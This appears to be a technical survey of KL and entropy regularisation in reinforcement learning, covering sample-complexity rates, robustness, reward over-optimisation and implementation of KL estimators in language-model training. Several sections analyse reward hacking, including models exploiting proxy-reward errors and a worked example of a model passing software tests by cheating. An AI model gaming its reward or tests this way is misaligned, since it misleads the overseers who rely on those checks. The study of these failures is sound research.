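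*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) gives two bounds for learning from recorded data. A pessimistic form of Q-learning needs about H⁷SAC/(τε) samples. Without pessimism, the rate is still 1/ε, but the bound contains the factor exp(H(H+1)/τ), which is about 10⁴⁸ for ten steps at τ = 1. No lower bound shows that this factor is necessary, so it may come from the proof rather than the algorithm.

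| Setting | Best known rate | Matching lower bound, apart from logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps, generative model | KH³/(ε · max(ε, τ)) samples | yes, for ε up to the order of H and H²/τ |
| Bandit, learning by trial | regret of A/τ or √(AT), whichever is smaller | yes |
| Bandit, recorded data | SAC/(ε · max(ε, τ)) samples | yes |
| Many steps, exploring to find a policy | H⁵S²A/(τε) samples | no |
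| Many steps, recorded data | H⁷SAC/(τε) samples | no |

### What happens to the saving on the task reward

All the fast rates concern the distance to the best regularised value. With a uniform reference policy, that value can fall short of the best task return by as much as τH log|A|. In the example with τ = 1 and four actions per state, this bound is about 139, while the largest possible return is 100, so an accuracy of 0.1 on the regularised objective gives no guarantee on the original one.

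To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on the task reward, the designer has to lower τ to about 0.1/139, or 0.0007. Since τ is then far below ε, max(ε, τ) equals ε and the problem again needs 10¹¹ samples. The same happens in any task where H log|A| is greater than 1.

This is a worst case. When the best actions are clearly better than the rest, the loss from regularisation shrinks exponentially as τ falls, but the gap also helps a learner without a regulariser. If the best action in every state is better than the others by at least Δ, that learner finds the optimal policy once its Q-errors are below Δ/2, which takes about KH³/Δ² samples. This is fewer than KH³/(ετ) when ε and τ are both well below Δ.

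A learner can have low regret on the regularised objective but high ordinary regret, as Ji and colleagues warn. With two levers worth 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the soft-optimal policy loses an average of 0.269 in task reward per pull. Over a million pulls, a learner that followed this policy exactly would have zero regularised regret and an ordinary regret of about 269,000.

At a high enough temperature, the learner needs no data. Liu proves that the reference policy's regularised value is within H³/(8τ) of the best possible. At H = 100 and τ = 1.25 million, the reference policy is therefore within 0.1 of the best regularised value, however badly it performs the task.

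### When the regularised objective is the goal

Needing fewer samples is a real benefit if the designer wants the soft-optimal policy itself. That is reasonable when the reference policy contains something valuable that the reward leaves out, as is usual for a KL penalty in language models, or when varied behaviour is part of the aim. A system that writes text or recommends films may need to offer several good answers, and a policy that maximises reward alone may give the same one every time.

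Zhao and colleagues (2025) connect the theory to the observation that large language models improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. The bounds are consistent with this observation, but they are weak evidence that regularisation is the cause. These models start from an already good policy, which would reduce the data needed with or without regularisation. The theoretical advantage also begins only near the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.05, the rates for the regularised and unregularised objectives are the same until the learner is within about 0.05 of the best regularised value.

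Many designers instead add entropy to encourage exploration or stabilise training, and would set τ to zero if they had unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. The relevant result for them is from Kozuno and colleagues, in which regularisation helps a simple algorithm reach the KH³/ε² limit but does not lower that limit.

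## Regularisation when the reward or the model is wrong

When the training reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, the policy that maximises it may be a bad one. The designer then wants the regulariser to change the optimal policy. In earlier sections, this change was a drawback that designers accepted for better exploration or faster learning. The same applies when a simulator's transition probabilities differ from those the agent will meet later.

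### Regularisation as a game against an adversary

Take a single choice between actions with rewards r(a), a reference policy π_ref and a temperature τ. Imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy π and then lowers the reward of each action by Δ(a), which can also be negative. The adversary has a limited budget:

Σₐ π_ref(a) exp( Δ(a)/τ ) ≤ 1

The worst alteration uses the whole budget, so suppose the sum is exactly 1. Then the numbers q(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) form a probability distribution, and Δ(a) equals τ log[q(a)/π_ref(a)]. The agent's average loss is therefore

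Σₐ π(a)Δ(a) = τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − τ KL(π ‖ q)

The adversary makes this as large as possible by choosing q = π, which leaves τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). So

Σₐ π(a)r(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over allowed Δ of Σₐ π(a)[ r(a) − Δ(a) ]

The left side is the KL-regularised objective, and the right side is the reward the policy earns under the worst allowed alteration, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends this equivalence to tasks with many states and to other convex regularisers.

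For two levers with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.5, the soft-optimal policy pulls the better lever 88% of the time. The worst alteration lowers that lever's reward by 0.283 and raises the other's by 0.717, so the agent earns 0.717 whichever lever it pulls. This equals the policy's regularised value. An agent that always pulled the better lever could earn as little as 0.653.

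### How little the guarantee covers

No term in the budget can exceed 1, so the adversary can lower an action's reward by at most

τ log( 1/π_ref(a) )

In the example, this limit is 0.347. If the better lever's true value is −10 and the proxy wrongly gives it 1, the error is 11, far outside the protected set. Protecting against an error that large would require a temperature of at least 15.9, at which the agent pulls the two levers almost equally often (51.6% against 48.4%). The limit is higher for actions that the reference policy seldom takes, reaching 13.8τ for an action with a probability of one in a million.

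The budget also implies that the altered rewards, averaged over the reference policy's choices, are at least as high as the original ones. It therefore rules out lowering both levers' rewards by 0.1. The guarantee covers errors about which action is better, but not a proxy that overstates the reward of every action.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) had proved a similar result for the entropy bonus, but training on a reward did not seem to make the agent robust for that same reward. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to the use of entropy instead of a divergence. In the two-lever example, the entropy bonus adds a constant 0.347 to the regularised value, raising it to 1.063. The better lever gives a reward of only 1, so no policy can reach 1.063 on the original reward, and a guarantee of that value can hold only for higher rewards.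 A KL penalty towards the uniform policy removes the constant, so the protected set includes the original reward again.

A designer can also choose the set of possible errors first and derive the regulariser from it, as Derman and colleagues do in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021). If the reward errors can be any vector of length at most ρ, the worst case lowers the average reward by ρ times the length of the vector of action probabilities, and that length is the regulariser. When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the regulariser also depends on the value function, hence "twice regularized". *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the practical motive, which is to get robustness guarantees from learning methods that need less computation. Standard robust methods often solve a separate worst-case problem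 at every update.

### When the transitions change

For altered transition probabilities, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound, and only for an agent trained on a different reward. With T steps per episode and positive rewards, the agent must maximise entropy plus

(1/T) log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state

The logarithm makes the agent cautious. A reward that is equally likely to be 1 or 100 has an average logarithm of 2.3, while a steady reward of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so the agent prefers the steady reward even though its average is lower. Computing the entropy of the next state requires some knowledge of the transition probabilities, unless that entropy is the same everywhere.

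The adversary's budget is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode, and it allows large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Eysenbach and Levine stress that useful robustness requires a fairly large entropy coefficient. Their measure of change divides each transition's old probability by its new one, so it is infinite if a transition that used to happen becomes impossible. The theorem therefore does not cover a solid wall across the agent's path. Random behaviour can evidently still help in cases the theorem does not cover. In a demonstration with a robot pushing a puck, the agent trained with entropy often steered round a newly added obstacle that the agent trained without it almost always hit.

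### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

When language models train on human preferences, the proxy is the learned reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022) that the KL penalty is more than a safety measure, because it makes this training a form of Bayesian inference. The soft-optimal policy, π*, gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the original language model times exp(r/τ). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r/τ) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, restate the regularised objective as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*, which is known as variational inference.

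Suppose the original model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%, and the reward model scores the second higher by 1. At τ = 0.5, this difference counts as evidence of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the second response, and its probability rises to 45%. At τ = 0.25, the evidence is about 55 to 1 and the probability rises to 86%.

Korbak and colleagues' main point is that, if one response scores highest, the best policy without the penalty always gives that response and loses the variety of the original model. They call this distribution collapse and see it as a flaw in the objective itself, since a language model is supposed to represent a distribution. This is a good reason to aim for π*, but it does not make the reward any more accurate, and Bayes' rule gives the wrong posterior when the likelihood is wrong. The argument also does not determine how large τ should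 be, although τ controls how much the reward influences π*.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

The early evidence on what goes wrong comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true human preferences throughout training would have been too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

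d · ( a − b log d )

where a and b depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. A model therefore loses its whole gain once its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score a model reached at a given divergence. The penalty limited how far the model moved, much as ending training early would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

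In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried to improve the proxy's worst case directly. They repeated the experiment with several reward models and optimised either the lowest score or an average reduced where the models disagreed. This lessened over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in their tests. Disagreement between the models indicates where the reward is uncertain, whereas a KL penalty's protected set depends only on τ and the reference policy.

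More recent experiments show the same rise and fall with other proxies. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, rewarded language models for responses that the original model considered likely, with no KL penalty. On a set of maths problems, the accuracy of the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 63.5% at an early checkpoint to 19.6% at the end of training. Short responses tend to have higher probabilities, so the reward favoured stopping early. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of the responses, accuracy ended at 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for a model trained on correct answers.

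*Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used a proxy that measures how much less predictable an answer becomes when the question is removed. Adding this proxy to a reward for correct answers raised the average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B from 69.1% to 71.4%. Using it as the only reward lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 53.0% to 21.0% and shortened the average answer from 765 tokens to 84.

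### When large errors are too common

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso identified a case in which no KL penalty is strong enough. They write the proxy as the true value of a response plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

Suppose that, among the original model's responses, the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One response in 10¹² then has an error of at least 10,000. Consider a policy that gives such a response once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its proxy reward rises by about 10, while its KL divergence is only

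0.001 × log( 0.001/10⁻¹² ) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02

A more extreme policy achieves a higher proxy reward with a smaller KL divergence. Errors of 10¹⁰ occur once in 10³⁰ responses, and a policy that chooses them once in 100,000 attempts raises the proxy reward by 100,000 at a KL divergence of 0.0006. Choosing even larger and rarer errors can make the proxy reward arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small, while the true value hardly changes. So the regularised objective has no maximum at any temperature.

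With normally distributed errors, the one-in-10¹² response has an error of only about 7 standard deviations. Choosing it once in a thousand attempts raises the mean proxy reward by 0.007 standard deviations, at the same KL divergence of 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy under a weak enough KL penalty leads to high true value when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value.

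The failure occurs because the error exceeds the adversary's budget. For a response with probability 10⁻¹², the budget covers errors up to 27.6τ, but the error here is 10,000. This limit grows logarithmically as responses become rarer, which is slower than the growth of heavy-tailed errors.

Real reward models have bounded outputs and language models have finitely many responses of a given length, so the reward cannot become infinite. The practical danger is a rare response whose error is large compared with τ log(1/π_ref). Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. Their theorem therefore does not explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The fall probably has a more ordinary cause, such as errors that depend on the true value.

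### Penalising where the agent ends up

In tasks with many steps, the usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state the agent visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) for comparing their occupancies instead, which measure how often each policy takes each action in each state.

Suppose an episode of 100 steps begins in a hall, where the reference policy opens a certain door 1% of the time and then stays in the room behind it. A policy that always opens the door has a total action-by-action KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, all from that one decision. A second policy chooses doors as the reference does, but at each later step it picks one of two harmless actions 65% of the time instead of 50%. Its total is about 4.5, so the usual penalty treats the two policies almost alike. But the first policy spends 99 steps in a room that the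 reference rarely enters, where nobody has checked the proxy. The KL divergence between a policy's occupancy and the reference's is 4.6 for the first policy and about 0.045 for the second.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in occupancy. Assume the proxy and the true reward have correlation c over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy is then c times the true reward plus √(1−c²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. Moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so

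gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy − √( (1−c²) χ² ) ] / c

With c = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² of 2.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. At a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

Unlike KL, χ² is also sensitive to heavy tails. The policy that raises the probability of a response from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a χ² of about a million. The bound requires only that the errors have finite variance, which the 1/x³ errors do.

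In four test settings, including language-model training, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² occupancy penalties prevented more damage than action-by-action KL penalties. The drawback is that an agent has to estimate its occupancies, whereas it can compute its action probabilities exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues train an additional network to make this estimate. The guarantee also requires the designer to know that the proxy is well correlated with the true reward under the reference policy.

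### Why teams dropped the penalty for checkable tasks

For maths and programming, designers can often replace the learned reward with an automatic check of the answer or a set of software tests. Many teams now train on such rewards without a KL penalty. Mittal and colleagues cite several large training efforts that drop it and others that keep it. They add that the penalty has attracted most interest for tasks without a checker, where a model can exploit the reward. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the arguments for dropping it are that the model can explore further and that training needs less memory, since no reference model is stored.

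Han and colleagues compared KL weights of 0.001 and zero when training Qwen3-1.7B. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each question and measures each answer's reward against the group's average. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of maths problems.

| Training reward | With KL | Without KL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 53.37 | 53.97 |
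| Correct answer and length penalty | 52.64 | 52.82 |
| Correct answer and self-aligned reward | 54.13 | 53.31 |

These differences are too small to be conclusive. Han and colleagues report no error bars, and the limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points. Some of that error cancels because the models answered the same questions, but chance differences between training runs add more. The penalty appeared to help only when the reward included a proxy, as one would hope, though a gap of 0.8 points is weak evidence.

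Theory also predicts that a KL weight of τ = 0.001 barely affects the best achievable accuracy. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the soft-optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by e^(1/τ), which is e^1000 here.

| τ | Reference solves 40% | Reference solves 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 22% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

At τ = 0.001 the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the optimal policy almost always solves any problem the reference model can ever solve. Han and colleagues' comparison therefore concerns the course of training, not the optimum. At larger weights, Shah and colleagues found that accuracy on maths problems fell as τ rose from 0.05 to 1, as the formula predicts. Mittal and colleagues also got better results on maths problems with lower KL weights, although they measured the divergence from a sharpened version of the original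 model.

A weight this small also gives little protection against a faulty checker. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but one response in a million passes the tests by cheating. To keep the soft-optimal policy from cheating more than half the time, τ has to be at least 1/log(10⁶), or about 0.07. At 0.001, the policy cheats almost every time. If the model can also solve the problem honestly 40% of the time at the start, and both kinds of response earn exactly 1, the penalty preserves the initial ratio of cheating to honest solutions. Removing a penalty of 0.001 therefore loses this tie-breaking effect, but very little protection against a loophole that earns more than the honest alternatives.

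### How good the checker has to be

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how an imperfect checker affects GRPO without a KL penalty. The paper defines J as the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. In its model, the probability of a wrong answer rises towards one if J is negative and falls towards zero if J is positive, so errors that leave J positive only slow learning down. Experiments on programming problems with artificial checker errors showed the same reversal at J = 0.

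This is reassuring about random errors, but systematic ones can change J during training. Suppose 90% of correct answers pass, and wrong answers pass only when they use a trick that always works, as 1% of them do at first. J starts at 0.89. If the model learns to use the trick in all its wrong answers, J falls to −0.1 and training favours wrong answers. Rad and colleagues note that both pass rates can drift in this way, in which case their equation gives only the current direction of learning. The experiments with artificial errors do not test this case.

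### When the software computes a different penalty

A language model has too many possible responses for software to compute the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's. Two common estimates are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimates have the right average when the tokens come from the current model, and K3 usually varies less. But an estimate of the penalty with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Adding the estimate to the reward accounts only for the change in how often the model picks each token, whereas adding it to the loss, which the software differentiates, accounts only for the change in the estimate itself.

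Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and picks one of them 90% of the time, while the reference is uniform. The table shows the average pull back towards the reference, measured as the gradient with respect to the log-odds. It also shows what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems.

| Estimate and where it goes | Pull towards reference | Training |
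|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 (correct) | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | partial or complete collapse |

When K3 is in the reward, the penalty pushes the model away from the reference, which may well explain the collapses. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss gives 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198, which is the correct value.

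GRPO normally has K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at each token. For a single choice, the optimum is then no longer the soft-optimal policy but

π(a) = τ π_ref(a) / ( λ − r(a) )

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With levers worth 1 and 0 and τ = 0.1, the agent pulls the worse lever 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.0045% under the intended penalty. The result that the loss in reward shrinks exponentially as τ falls does not hold for this penalty, whose loss is roughly proportional to τ.

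Models trained with K1 in the reward scored higher than those with K3 in the loss. At τ = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on maths and 19% on science questions outside the training material. For Llama-3.1-8B, the improvements were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues measured the models' entropy and divergence but could not use them to explain the difference.

In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, training without a KL penalty did best. The penalty did help when the model learned from answers generated by earlier versions of itself, a common way to save time in large training runs. With answers 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training on number puzzles was unstable without a penalty and stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

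These results all concern how the penalty is implemented. They show that teams who compared training with and without a KL penalty may have tested a different penalty from the one in the theory. Because the reward in these tests was an accurate check of the answer, the results don't measure how well a correct penalty protects against a wrong reward.

### Reference policies that move

If the best policy lies far from the original model, a fixed reference hinders training. One remedy is to replace the reference with the current model from time to time. The effects of successive phases add up, as they do with a KL penalty towards the previous policy, so ten phases at τ = 0.5 are equivalent to one at τ = 0.05 if each reaches its optimum. Each phase still keeps the policy close to that phase's reference, but repeated resets steadily remove the protection against a wrong reward.

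*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes the reference depend on the latest answer of the model being trained. The original model receives the question and this answer, which it corrects as little as possible. Training then makes the corrected version more likely, provided it earns a higher reward. If the answer is already sound, the original model returns it unchanged, which adds almost no constraint.

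In tests on dialogue and programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward levelled off under a fixed KL penalty, and rose and then collapsed without any constraint. With the corrected answers it kept rising, even as the model moved far from the original. On four programming benchmarks, a smaller model trained this way scored on average 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO, a GRPO-style method without a KL penalty.

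The programming results suggest that a constraint can prevent incoherent output without keeping the model close to its starting point. The dialogue results are harder to interpret because the score is the learned reward itself. The method also uses that reward to decide which corrections to accept, so if the reward scores a bad answer above its correction, the method discards the correction.

### Loss of entropy during training

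Language models usually become more certain and less varied during reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports a fall in entropy during GRPO training and proposes an explanation based on the similarity between the model's internal representations of different texts. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between representations was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. When representations point in similar directions, one part of each update raises a rewarded token's probability in other contexts too. Sampled tokens tend to be ones the model already gave a high probability, so the update strengthens existing preferences. However, this argument applies to rewarded answers, and answers with below-average rewards have the opposite effect.

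Some loss of entropy is unavoidable when a model learns. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 30% and 10%, and a wrong one with probability 60%. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of the other two, their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.56. Tan and Hong analyse training of this kind, in which the model follows the natural gradient and its distance from the soft-optimal policy depends only on its accuracy.

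Under the plain gradient, the entropy continues to fall. The likelier of two equally rewarded answers gets the larger update, so the ratio of their probabilities grows. Rad and colleagues prove that in their model of GRPO, the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually ends up with all the probability. This isn't needed to maximise the reward, because any mixture of the correct answers would score just as well.

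In theory, a KL penalty changes the outcome because its soft-optimal policy keeps the ratio of 3 to 1 at every temperature above zero. In practice, a very small penalty weight may be too weak to counteract the gradient before training ends. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the models with K1 in the reward had lower entropy but higher accuracy than those with K3 in the loss, so low entropy does not always mean worse performance.
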